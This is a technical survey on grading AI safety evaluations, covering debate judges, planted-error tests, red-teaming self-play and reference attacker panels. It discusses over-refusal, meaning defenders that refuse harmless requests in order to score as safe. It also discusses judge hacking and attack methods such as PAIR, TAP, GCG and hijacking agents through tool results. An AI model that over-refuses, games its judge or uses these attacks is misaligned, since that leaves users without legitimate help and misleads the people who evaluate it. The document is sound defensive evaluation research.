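Scores are comparable only if the judge stays frozen, but debaters can exploit a frozen judge more easily as they get stronger. A recent version of an image experiment from Irving and colleagues' 2018 paper measured this effect. The judge is a small neural network that sees only 4 of an image's 36 squares. An agent that sees the whole image claims that it shows, for example, the digit 7, and reveals squares to support that claim. In the debate version, an opponent chooses half of the revealed squares to undermine the claim.

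The researchers adjusted the agents' strength by quantilization, in which an agent ranks all the available squares and picks one at random from the top k. With k = 1 it always picks the top-ranked square, and with k equal to the number of available squares it picks entirely at random.

The first judge was trained on randomly chosen squares and then frozen. Without an opponent, the agent named the right class less often as it grew stronger, and its accuracy fell by 3 to 23 percentage points from the weakest setting to the strongest, depending on the set of images. With an opponent, accuracy at the strongest setting stayed within about four points of accuracy at the weakest. Debate therefore looked much better than a single agent at the strongest setting.

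The researchers then kept retraining the judge on the squares that the agents chose, and the advantage of debate essentially disappeared. On handwritten digits, for example, accuracy was about 94% with or without an opponent. The opponent had mostly been keeping the agent away from unusual combinations of squares that the frozen judge misclassified. Even with the frozen judge, debate never beat an average of the judge's outputs over all possible sets of four squares by more than 2.9 points.

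These agents searched through the possible moves in a tiny game, so language models may behave differently. But the experiment gives a reason to remeasure a frozen judge's accuracy for each new debater, since a judge that was reliable with an older model may be much less reliable with a newer one.

### Proofs that assume near-best play

Researchers have proved that honesty wins in some kinds of debate, but the proofs assume that the players' strategies are close to best responses. One of these is prover-estimator debate, which is designed to stop a dishonest debater from hiding a mistake inside a claim too hard for anyone to refute. A prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks the claim it thinks the estimator is most wrong about, and they repeat the process until a trusted checker can settle the remaining claim.

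In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play this game on reading questions from QuALITY. The estimator's probabilities did not become steadily more accurate. The prover's average reward stayed negative or close to zero, and the 1-billion-parameter prover hardly changed during training. In a sample debate, the smaller claims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability of around 50%.

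Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory do not match what this kind of training can teach, and that the failure isn't just a matter of scale. Their evidence for this is thin. In the main experiment, the prover received at most 20 updates, one every five rounds, so it may have had too little training. In any case, both players were far from best responses, and the proof did not apply to them.

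If a frozen reference debater plays badly, a model can beat it without being honest, even in a game where honesty would win under near-perfect play. A developer can get some idea of how far the reference debater falls short of that level by training an exploiter against it.

### What to report with a debate score

Two debate scores are comparable only if they come from the same judge, questions, sides and length limits. The judge's instructions must also be the same. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a simpler judge prompt cut the measured benefit of debate from 14 points to 7 for one of the pairs. The developer should also report whether the judge reasons before it answers and how many votes it casts.

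The questions need to be hard enough that the debaters make mistakes. If nearly every answer is correct, a critic can usually win only by misleading the judge.

"Sides" covers which answer each debater defends, who speaks last, and whether a critic may concede. Letting both debaters choose their answers freely can undermine the test. In one version of the image experiment, both agents could name the same class, and they often did, which left neither with a reason to reveal useful squares. On handwritten digits, the first agent's answer was right about 90% of the time, but the judge, which couldn't see that answer, was right only about 58% of the time.

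Length limits matter because a longer debate gives the models more computation as well as more argument. Arcadia Alignment checked this by giving the proposer extra thinking time equal to the length of the longest debate. Debate still did better on programming and visual puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on formal proofs.

If an answer key exists, the developer should report a, t and f alongside the win rate, so that readers can see which of them changed. But these figures usually cover only the final answer. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and their accuracy measure would count that as a success.

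### Planted errors instead of an answer key

Many of the tasks that debate is meant for have no answer key. A developer can partly make up for this by taking work that experts believe is sound, planting an error in a copy, and having the critic attack both versions before the judge. Suppose a harsh critic gets the judge to reject 70% of the sound versions and 75% of the altered ones, while a careful critic gets it to reject 15% of the sound versions and 70% of the altered ones. The harsh critic wins 72.5% of these debates and the careful one only 42.5%. But the judge's rejection rate is only 5 percentage points higher for altered versions than for sound ones with the harsh critic, compared with 55 points with the careful one, so the careful critic is far more useful.

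Researchers have recently built such tests for AI systems that review scientific papers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. Current models found the first set of errors so easily that the test was useless, so the researchers had to make the errors subtler by deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. For example, they removed the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure. The test doesn't count false alarms, so a reviewer that objected to everything would do well on it.

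*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses a design that avoids this. Reviewers see four versions of each paper, one clean and three with a few errors each, and their complaints about the clean version show how often they raise false alarms. But the clean version may contain unnoticed mistakes, and *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) warns that automatic scoring will count finding a real error as a false alarm. A planted error can also turn out to be an acceptable alternative. For *Tampered ML* (2026), human reviewers compared original and altered experiment designs side by side, chose the sounder one, and then judged whether the planted flaw was valid.

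Planted errors can also test the judge alone. *EngTrace* (2025) planted 120 defects in engineering solutions. Half changed a single digit, and half misstated a rule or formula without changing any number. Four model judges saw each step with and without its defect, and they labeled at most about a third of the misstated rules as errors. A debate score from such a judge would be weak evidence of whether a model understands the principles it uses.

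With planted errors, a developer can even estimate a model's accuracy without an answer key. Rearranging the formula for the win rate gives

a = (w − f) / (t − f)

The sound versions are used to estimate t, and the altered ones to estimate f. With a win rate of 70%, a t of 80% and an f of 30%, the model's estimated accuracy is 80%. But if the judge accepts 55% of the model's own wrong answers, its true accuracy is only 60%. Underestimating f is likely after training, because a model that has learned to win will tend to make mistakes that its judge overlooks, while planted errors reflect someone else's idea of a mistake. The developer could have a strong model write the altered versions and keep those that contain real errors and that the judge misses most often. This would raise the estimate of f and give a more cautious estimate of accuracy.

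## How have attackers and defenders trained against each other been graded?

Researchers have mostly graded defenders on stored attack prompts, which take little compute to run and are easy to share but can't adapt to the defender. Some groups have also used frozen attacker models, checkpoints from the same training run, and attackers that can test an attack on the defender before committing to it. Defenders usually score worse as attackers become more able to adapt to them. A defender can also look much better than it is by refusing most requests, so an attack success rate means little without a measure of how the defender handles harmless requests.

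### Stored attack prompts

A stored set of attack prompts is the simplest reference opponent in red-teaming. Every defender faces the same attacks, and another laboratory can rerun the test years later. Liu and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam on 14 safety benchmarks, 11 of which are stored sets. Nine of these sets contain harmful requests, some plain and some disguised, and two contain harmless ones. The other three benchmarks are live attack methods, which write new prompts for each defender.

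The Self-RedTeam study used stored sets of attacks to measure whether training against an attacker that learns produces a better defender. It trained one copy of the open model Qwen2.5-14B by self-play and another only as a defender, against a static collection of attacks. On disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, the attack success rate was 74.2% for the original model, 50.5% after static training and 37.2% after self-play. The difference between the two methods was smaller on HarmBench, another standard set (8.4% after static training and 6.4% after self-play), and absent on DAN (10.4% and 10.6%). Defenders trained on static attacks quickly reached almost perfect scores against those attacks, so their training scores did not predict that they would do worse elsewhere. WildJailbreak was not entirely new to the self-play model, however, because Self-RedTeam's seed requests came from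 the same collection.

Even when the attacks are fixed, scores can vary because the replies still have to be judged. Two other projects used Self-RedTeam as a baseline. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) introduced AdvGame, which trains separate attacker and defender models at the same time. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) also used separate models but trained them in turns, freezing one while the other learned. Both groups tested the public release of Self-RedTeam for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives attack success rates on disguised harmful requests, before and after self-play training.

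| Stored set | Tested by Self-RedTeam's developers | Tested by AdvGame's developers | Tested by MAGIC's developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 86.4% → 48.9% | 69.6% → 41.1% | 70.1% → 44.2% |
| HarmBench | 27.8% → 16.1% | 31.6% → 16.8% | 36.3% → 23.7% |
| WildGuardTest | 30.3% → 17.9% | 38.6% → 22.0% | 36.5% → 25.5% |
| DAN | 39.0% → 22.2% | 36.3% → 36.3% | 32.7% → 32.3% |

The three groups reported attack success rates on WildJailbreak ranging from 69.6% to 86.4% for the same original model. All three found that training clearly improved results on the first three sets. On DAN, Self-RedTeam's developers found that training cut the rate by over 40%, while the other two groups found almost no change. The groups used different judges. Liu and colleagues relied mainly on the WildGuard classifier, Paulus and colleagues on GPT-4o, and Wen and colleagues on the Qwen3Guard classifier, counting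 borderline replies as harmful. The public release may also differ slightly from the copies behind the published figures. Whatever the cause, a success rate on a benchmark can't simply be carried over from one paper to another.

WildGuard also supplied the reward in Self-RedTeam's training, so part of the improvement could be judge hacking. To check this, Liu and colleagues trained another copy with Qwen3Guard as the judge and scored it with WildGuard. That copy did better than the WildGuard-trained copy on 8 of the 11 stored benchmarks. If the models had mostly learned their judge's errors, training with one judge and scoring with another should have lowered the score.

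How a developer collects the prompts matters too. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) alternates between training an attacker to break the current defender and training the defender on the attacks that worked. The original defender, Llama 3.1 8B, refused none of the roughly 800 attacks in this training set, but only because the researchers had kept the ones that beat it. After the first stage of its training, it refused 48% of them. Using such a set to compare Llama with another model would make Llama look weaker even if the two were equally robust.

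### The defender that refuses everything

A defender that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0% against any attacker, even one trained specifically to beat it, so it gets a perfect score if attack success is the only metric. Similarly, a rock-paper-scissors player who picks moves at random can't be exploited, but has no advantage over any opponent.

Some real defenses come close to this. Liu and colleagues tested an earlier method called LLM-LAT, which almost eliminated harmful replies from Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested harmless requests that sound alarming, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. The defended model answered 0.4% of these, compared with 92.4% for the original model.

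The usual safeguard is to include harmless requests and report how many the defender answers. Wen and colleagues did this for versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained in several ways.

| Training | Disguised harmful requests that succeeded | Disguised harmless requests answered | Alarming-sounding harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Plain harmful requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
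| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Attacker that also learns (MAGIC) | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

MAGIC is the worst of the three training methods on attack success alone, but the other columns make it the best for most purposes, because each alternative refuses many more harmless requests of at least one kind. Testing on a single set of harmless requests isn't enough to reveal this problem. The model trained without an attacker answered 99.6% of the harmless requests in the last column but refused half of those in the middle column, apparently because it had learned to treat the disguise itself as a sign of harm.

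Ordinary harmless requests are an even easier test. The CHASE defender refused none of 100 everyday requests, but its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 7.42 to 5.50. Markasserithodi and colleagues also report that it became more likely to refuse harmless requests involving fiction or role-play. To detect this kind of over-refusal, a tester needs harmless requests that resemble attacks as closely as the harmful ones do.

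Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) trained FORK, a guardrail, which is a separate model that approves or rejects each action an AI agent proposes. They paired every harmful goal with a harmless one in the same simulated setting, with the same tools, so the guardrail couldn't separate them by topic. They also ran harmless tasks with no attacker present because, they note, rejecting everything would otherwise have looked like the best policy.

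They then tried the guardrail's rules on three language models. On tests where every request was harmful, the Qwen3-32B version had the lowest average attack success rate. It was also stricter on those tests, but this could not lower its score because there were no harmless requests to block. On another benchmark that included harmless tasks, the agents completed 87.8% of those tasks with this version and about 93% with the other two. This version also let through more attacks there, 13.7% compared with 9.1% and 10.2%.

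### What the equilibrium guarantee assumes

The refuse-everything defender also appears in the proof that Self-RedTeam's defender is safe at a Nash equilibrium. In the idealized game, the defender scores −1 for an unsafe reply and 0 or more for a safe one. Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal always counts as safe and scores 0.

1. Suppose the game is at equilibrium, but the defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt.
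2. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1.
3. At equilibrium the attacker is already doing as well as it can, so the defender's score must be −1 now.
4. The defender could raise its score to at least 0 by refusing everything. It would therefore want to change its strategy, which contradicts the supposition that this was an equilibrium.

The proof assumes an attacker that can find and send any prompt and a reward model that recognizes every unsafe reply. The proof guarantees safe replies but not useful ones. In training, both players also earn rewards for using the right format, and the attacker earns one for keeping the meaning of the original request. Liu and colleagues interpret these extra rewards as limits on what each player may do, so the guarantee covers only attackers that stay within those limits.

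Wen and colleagues add that this guarantee holds only on average. A defender whose replies vary at random could sometimes answer a prompt unsafely, provided its other replies to that prompt scored well enough and the attacker had no reason to send the prompt. Their own theorem rules this out by using a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender gives its best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Safety then follows almost immediately if a safe reply is always available. The hard part is reaching this equilibrium, and neither theorem shows that training does so.

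### A frozen attacker model

A frozen attacker can write a new attack for each request, but it doesn't learn from its failures. Paulus and colleagues used their trained attacker this way to write ten prompts for each harmful request in HarmBench, and they counted a success if any of the ten worked. They also ran three established attack methods on the same defenders. PAIR and TAP revise their prompts after seeing the defender's replies, and GCG requires access to the defender's weights. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

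| Attacker | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame's attacker, frozen | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |

The first row alone would be weak evidence for AdvGame, because its defender had trained against that attacker. The second and third rows are better evidence, since PAIR and TAP took no part in the training and AdvGame's lead is about as large. The lead disappears under GCG, whose prompts are unreadable to people, whereas AdvGame deliberately focuses on readable attacks. So the AdvGame defender is more robust than Self-RedTeam to readable attacks but no better against unreadable ones, a difference that averaging the four rows would hide.

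The original model is a useful fixed reference for grading both sides. Since the attacker is the same across the first row, the fall from 55.6% to 11.3% is due to the change in defender. Comparing the attacker's 55.6% with an untrained attacker's rate against the same original model would show how much the attacker learned.

Frozen attackers also serve as training opponents, and four groups have compared them with attackers that learn. In AdvGame, the "fixed" attacker learned only to write in the correct format. On WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded 16.6% of the time against a defender trained with this attacker, and 8.5% of the time against one whose attacker kept learning. On HarmBench the two rates were almost equal, at 5.1% and 4.7%. Other design choices made a bigger difference. When the judge rated replies one at a time instead of comparing them in pairs, the WildJailbreak rate rose to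 30.8%. Both players' reward curves looked better in that run, but they were misleading because a different judge had produced them.

MAGIC's defender blocked more attacks when trained against a frozen attacker, but it also refused more harmless requests (see "The defender that refuses everything"). In FORK, by contrast, training against only the initial attacker raised attack success on new tasks from 31.1% to 35.8%, and agents completed fewer harmless tasks while under attack. Man and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of that difference may be chance. Wallace and colleagues found that defenders became robust fastest, and ended up most robust, when their attacker learned alongside them. Defenders trained against frozen attackers did less well, even when those attackers could test their attacks before submitting them.

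Together, these results favor attackers that learn, though the defender's benefit is sometimes fewer successful attacks and sometimes fewer needless refusals.

### Attackers and defenders from different stages

Cross-play between checkpoints can show whether each side is still improving. Wen and colleagues matched attackers and defenders from different stages of MAGIC's training, using 320 requests from HarmBench. The attackers improved early, the defenders adapted, and the results then settled. The researchers describe this as an equilibrium, but both sides could instead have stopped learning.

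The FORK project has a more detailed table. Its attacker and guardrail took turns updating, starting with the attacker, until each had gone through four updates. The updates changed only their written rules and tactics, not the underlying language models. Man and colleagues then tested every version of the attacker against every version of the guardrail on 65 pairs of tasks, allowing five attempts at each harmful goal.

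| Guardrail | Average attack success | Most successful attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 51.0% | Third |
| After first update | 36.5% | Third |
| After second update | 32.7% | Third |
| After third update | Between 32.7% and 37.5% | Second |
| After fourth update | Between 32.7% and 37.5% | Fourth |

Nearly all of the guardrail's improvement came from its first two updates. The last column shows that the newest attacker was the hardest opponent for only one of the five guardrails, which is a reason to keep several attackers for testing.

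However, the evidence for that column is thin. Each pair of tasks accounts for about 1.5 percentage points, and two of the three later attackers beat their predecessors by about that much against the guardrail used at the time. The third gained 4.7 points, or about three pairs. A different set of 65 tasks could easily have produced a different list of strongest attackers.

Man and colleagues also warn that these were the training tasks, so the table describes training and doesn't estimate performance on new tasks. They used the table to choose which guardrail to deploy, and picked the one from the second update because it had the lowest average attack success rate and the lowest worst case, 35.9%. Choosing the best guardrail on training data usually makes its score too optimistic, but attacks succeeded at a similar rate, 31.1%, when the same agent and guardrail models faced new tasks and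 a new attacker. The new attacker might have been weaker, so this is only mildly reassuring.

Past opponents were also useful in training. Before each update, FORK chose a mixture of past opponents that put the most weight on the hardest ones. Using only the latest opponent instead raised attack success on new tasks to 36.2%.

### Attackers that can try again

An attacker that sees the defender's replies can use each failure to plan its next attempt. Man and colleagues compared AgentDojo, a benchmark of stored attacks on AI agents, with FORK-World, their own test with a live attacker. About two thirds of FORK-World's scenarios come from AgentDojo. The agents in this comparison had no guardrail.

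| Agent | Stored attacks (AgentDojo) | Live attacker (FORK-World) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.2% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 32.7% | 95.0% |

The first two agents look almost immune to stored attacks. The live attacker could adapt, but it also had other advantages. It had five attempts at each goal instead of one, which matters little here, since five independent attempts with a 0.2% success rate would give only 1%. It could also rewrite the user's own message to the agent, which probably matters a great deal because an agent is supposed to do what its user asks. The table therefore shows the combined effect of adapting and having more access.

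CHASE offers a comparison without that complication. On stored attacks that PAIR had written for other models, the CHASE defender had an attack success rate of 0%. When PAIR attacked the defender directly and could revise its prompts, training had reduced the attacks' score by only 20% to 28%. That score comes from a grading method called StrongREJECT:

score = (1 − r) × (c + s − 2) / 8

Here r is 1 if the defender refuses and 0 if it doesn't, and c and s rate from 1 to 5 how convincing and how specific the reply is. A reply rated 4 for convincingness and 3 for specificity scores 0.625, and any refusal scores 0. The two results use different measures and judges, so their sizes aren't directly comparable, but a tester who had only the stored attacks would have considered PAIR solved.

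The average score fell by 43.2% across five attack methods not used in training. On one of the two test sets, one method scored higher against the trained defender (0.115) than against the original (0.040), though both scores are low. Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute the modest result against PAIR to the limits of a single training cycle. Their design allows further rounds, in which the attacker trains against the hardened defender and the defender then trains on the attacks that still work. Attack success at the start of each round would not by itself measure the defender's progress, because the attacker carries over what it learned before. A tester would need a fresh attacker each time.

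Man and colleagues note that adaptive attackers have routinely broken defenses that developers had tested only against fixed attacks. Their own live attacker adapts during a test but doesn't train against the frozen guardrail, and they acknowledge that an attacker trained against it might find other failures.

### GPT-Red as attacker and examiner

OpenAI's GPT-Red, published in July 2026, is the largest attempt so far to use one trained attacker as a common opponent for several models. It started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained with about as much compute as OpenAI spends on reinforcement learning for one of its recent production models. Wallace and colleagues trained it against a population of defenders that included past models up to GPT-5.5. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled into a narrow range of attacks. With many defenders, each robust in different ways,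 it had to find each one's weakness.

In a cross-play table for one type of task, later attacker checkpoints did better than earlier ones against almost every defender checkpoint. This result is more orderly than FORK's and suggests that the attacker was gaining general skill without losing what had worked before. Attackers trained alone against a frozen defender did well against that defender but worse against others.

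Wallace and colleagues also gave GPT-Red scenarios from a public 2025 competition in which people tried to hijack AI agents. The defender was GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in more scenarios than the human competitors did, and in more than GPT-5.5 did with the same ability to query the defender. In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each made three runs at ten unfamiliar tasks against a small coding agent. They did about equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. A tester using only the easy tasks would have missed this difference. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

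OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and tested the result against both stored and live attacks.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Could the attacker respond to GPT-5.6? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and attacks on tasks left out of training | No | Resisted more than 50% on every set, and up to 89% |
| Attacks written by people in the 2025 competition | No | Resisted all, after correction of one grading error |
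| GPT-Red attacking GPT-5.6 in the competition's scenarios | Yes | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |

For the first test, the researchers measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks worked on a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also left one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and the whole area of coding agents out of training. These results look worse than the live test result, even though stored attacks can't adapt, partly because the researchers chose some of the stored attacks for their strength. Errors in the automatic grading also keep any model from reaching 100% on some sets.

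In the live test, GPT-Red attacked each model from GPT-5.3 onwards under the same conditions, and its success rate fell with every new model. The rate of under 4% is an average over attempts, so an attacker with many tries could break a larger share of the scenarios. But the test left out the extra protections around OpenAI's models in real products, so the rate is higher than a real attacker would achieve.

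The comparison favors GPT-5.6 in two ways. GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red itself, while the earlier models had trained only on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. GPT-Red had also trained against past models up to GPT-5.5, probably including most of the older defenders in the comparison, but not against GPT-5.6. These advantages, rather than greater general robustness, could explain some of the drop to under 4%.

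It is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The scenarios were new to both models, and GPT-Red could write fresh attacks and revise them after seeing GPT-5.6's replies. GPT-5.6 also withstood human-written attacks, but people wrote those before GPT-5.6 existed and had no chance to adapt them to it. Similarly, a patched version of KataGo held off a known adversary until that adversary trained further. Training GPT-Red further against a frozen GPT-5.6 would show whether the same thing happens to GPT-5.6.

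GPT-5.6-Sol's 73.9% on FORK-World is consistent with OpenAI's result because the two tests differed. GPT-Red could change only a single tool result or a few unprotected files. The FORK-World attacker could also rewrite the user's request, and FORK-World counted a scenario as broken if any of five attempts succeeded. Still, a reader who saw only one of the three figures (0.2%, 4% or 73.9%) would judge GPT-5.6's safety very differently depending on which one it was.

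The published results also do not show how much of the improvement came from greater caution. Wallace and colleagues say they measure how often GPT-5.6 refuses harmless requests, but they give no figure.

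## How should a reference panel for a safety evaluation be built, scored and kept?

A good reference panel contains opponents from independent sources that vary in strength and style, and the developer keeps all of them out of training. Reasonable scoring rules can rank the same two models in opposite orders, so the tester should publish the result against each opponent, along with the average, the worst case and the result of an exploiter trained against each model. The panel also needs upkeep, because its members stay the same while the models it tests improve.

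### Why one opponent is not enough

Developers often rank language models by comparing each one with a single fixed baseline. In AlpacaEval, a popular test of this kind, a judge model reads two answers to the same instruction, one from the model being tested and one from GPT-4-Turbo, and picks the better. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of baseline matters by using each of 20 models in turn as the baseline, producing 20 rankings. Only four of the 20 models had the same rank in all of them. Between any two rankings, an average of 61% of the models kept their place.

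The judge's preferences on single instructions sometimes formed cycles. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, this happened on 4% to 8.5% of instructions in four trios of models, most often when the three models were about equally good. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, it happened on 21% to 23%.

One cause was position bias, a judge's tendency to favor an answer because it comes first or second in the prompt. Xu and colleagues reduced it by showing the judge each pair in both orders. No cycles then remained in the models' overall win rates, but the rankings still depended on the baseline. For example, GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, so the two should have had the same win rate against Claude 3 Opus, but GPT-4-Turbo won 72% and GPT-4o won 68%. Both small departures like this and ordinary noise can change the order of closely matched models.

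As a remedy, they compared every model with every other and fitted ratings to all the results. The correlation with a ranking based on human votes rose modestly, from 0.950 to 0.964, but adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 takes 19 sets of comparisons instead of one. Another version uses a method like binary search to pair the new model with opponents close to its estimated strength. It needs only five sets and did nearly as well. In red-teaming, two defenders can't attack each other, so the equivalent is to test every defender against every reference attacker.

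Ratings anchored to one fixed opponent can still change when the other agents in the pool change. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play five board games. In preliminary tests, they saw the Elo ratings of fixed agents change considerably when they changed which other agents took part. They give no figures, but the earlier rock-paper-scissors example shows how this can happen even with an anchor. Adding the second scissors player put rock 184 points above paper while scissors stayed at zero, so anchoring the scale to scissors would have made no difference.

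Ota and colleagues relied mainly on win rates against a frozen opponent and used Elo only as supplementary information. Those win rates depend on that one opponent but not on the rest of the pool.

### Choosing the members

Above all, the panel's members should be developed independently, because no scoring rule can reveal a weakness that every member overlooks. A red-teaming panel could combine attackers that different laboratories trained from different base models, human-written attacks, and an automatic search such as GCG. A debate panel could use models from several companies as critics. The developer's old checkpoints are useful for detecting forgetting, but the tester should report results against them separately.

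At least one attacker should be very simple, because without one for comparison, a tester could mistake the effect of repeating a request for the effect of a clever method. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its replies more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study with a slightly different judge, the best of 17 published attack methods had scored 88% on the same model. The requests also need checking, since many of the 160 were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

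The members should also vary in strength. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 models as the single baseline for a 750-prompt test and compared each resulting ranking with one based on comparing all pairs of models. Baselines of middling strength came closest. The correlation was 0.96 with Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, but only 0.82 with OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts didn't help rank the others. The choice of baseline affected the rankings about as much as the choice of judge.

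A prompt helps separate two models only if they get different verdicts against the baseline. If one model does better on 55% of such prompts, a tester needs 617 of them for a good chance of detecting the difference. With o3 as the baseline, 45% of prompts separated a typical pair of models, so the test would need about 1,370 prompts in total. With the most informative baseline, 61% did, so the test would need about 1,010, which is still more than 750.

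Reference attackers can be uninformative in the same way. An attacker that breaks every defender 99% of the time, or never breaks any of them, can't show which defender is more robust. Most of a panel should therefore fall between these extremes for the current generation of models. A few members outside that range are still useful, because a very strong attacker will become informative as defenders improve, and a very weak one that suddenly starts to succeed is a warning. A short trial can identify unsuitable members, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues needed only ten prompts to find the least informative baselines.

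Results are the best way to judge differences in style. If two attackers look different but break the same 38 of 40 test cases against every defender, the second adds almost nothing. The tester can check for this by running all the candidate attackers against a few old defenders and comparing which cases each attacker breaks. This check would have found several near-copies in the rock-paper-scissors panel.

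Keeping the panel's members out of training means leaving their attacks out of the training data and also not using their scores to choose a checkpoint. If a developer runs the panel on 20 checkpoints and releases the one with the best score, the panel has influenced the model. Suppose all 20 are equally robust, with a true attack success rate of 20%, and the tester measures each one with 400 trials. The best one will appear to have a rate of about 16% by luck. A developer can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint with one panel and testing it with another.

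### Equal attempts and a judge checked on each model

A panel's scores are comparable only if every model faces the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison of two attack methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. The researchers had generated 392 replies to each request for the first method and judged the most promising one, but had generated only one reply for the second. Extra attempts alone raise a success rate, so we can't tell from these figures which method is better.

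The judge can also favor one defender over another, even if it is equally accurate on both. Suppose attackers really break each of two defenders in half of their attempts, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each.

| | Successful attacks the judge catches | Failed attacks it counts as successes | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First defender | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| Second defender | 90% | 30% | 60% |

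The second defender looks much less safe, but the whole difference comes from the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each model, which would require people to label a sample of each defender's replies.

### Two defenders and five scores

In an invented example, four reference attackers each attack defenders X and Y 400 times. The laboratory then trains an exploiter against each defender, using the same method and computing budget.

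| Attacker | Success against X | Success against Y |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 20% |
| Second | 5% | 20% |
| Third | 5% | 20% |
| Fourth | 45% | 20% |
| Trained exploiter | 70% | 35% |

The defender that looks safer depends on the scoring rule.

| Score | X | Y | Safer defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the four | 15% | 20% | X |
| Worst of the four | 45% | 20% | Y |
| Nash averaging | 20% | 20% | Tie |
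| Attackers that find it harder to break | 3 | 1 | X |
| Trained exploiter | 70% | 35% | Y |

The plain average is a reasonable estimate of how often attacks will succeed if real attackers use the four methods equally often. If a fraction q of real attacks use the fourth method, the success rate against X is 5 + 40q percent, which exceeds Y's 20% once q is above 37.5%. Real attackers tend to copy whatever works, so q is likely to rise after someone discovers the fourth method. Y is therefore the better choice for a product that people will attack deliberately and repeatedly.

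The exploiters' results also favor Y. Against X, the exploiters succeeded 25 percentage points more often than the panel's best attacker, and against Y, 15 points more often. Both figures are lower bounds on how much the panel missed. Before choosing Y, the laboratory would also have to check that Y's steadier results don't come from refusing more harmless requests.

### Nash averaging

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* proposes Nash averaging to stop copies from distorting a score. The method treats the table of results as a game between two imaginary players. One picks a defender and wants attacks to fail, while the other picks a reference attacker and wants attacks to succeed. Each may choose at random, with any probabilities. The attacking player's probabilities at a Nash equilibrium become the weights for the average. If several sets of weights qualify, the method uses the most even one.

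Copies lose their influence because they give the attacking player no new options. In rock-paper-scissors, each player has a weight of one third. If a second scissors player joins, rock and paper each keep one third and the two scissors players get one sixth each. Nash averaging therefore still rates all the players as equal.

For defenders X and Y, the fourth attacker must have a weight of at least 37.5%, or the defending player would do better to pick X. The most even weights that satisfy this are 37.5% for the fourth attacker and about 20.8% for each of the others. These weights give X a score of 0.375 × 45 + 0.625 × 5 = 20%, the same as Y's. If the tester adds ten copies of the first attacker, X's plain average falls from 15% to about 8%, but its Nash average stays at 20%.

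Copies can still have a small effect when more than one set of weights is an equilibrium, because Nash averaging uses the most even set, and which set is most even depends on how many copies there are. If the tester instead adds one copy of the fourth attacker, equal weights of 20% for all five attackers become an equilibrium, and X's Nash average rises to 21%.

A bigger problem for safety testing is that a model's Nash average depends on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose the laboratory adds a third defender, Z, which every reference attacker breaks 10% of the time. The defending player now always picks Z, and weighting the four attackers equally is an equilibrium. With those weights, X's score drops from 20% to 15%, which puts it ahead of Y, although neither defender has changed. A laboratory couldn't use such a score to track one model over several years.

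Nash averaging can also discard most of the data. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot and colleagues used it to compare eight agents on 54 Atari games, and it gave weight to only four of the games. When they added human players and a player that moves at random, it again gave weight to four games, but only one of them was among the original four. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* acknowledges that the method takes an adversarial view and takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to prefer other weights.

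### Attackers as voters

Lanctot and colleagues suggest using voting rules instead. They treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents from best to worst, and a voting rule combines the rankings. In red-teaming, each reference attacker would rank the defenders by how hard they are to break. X would then win by three votes to one.

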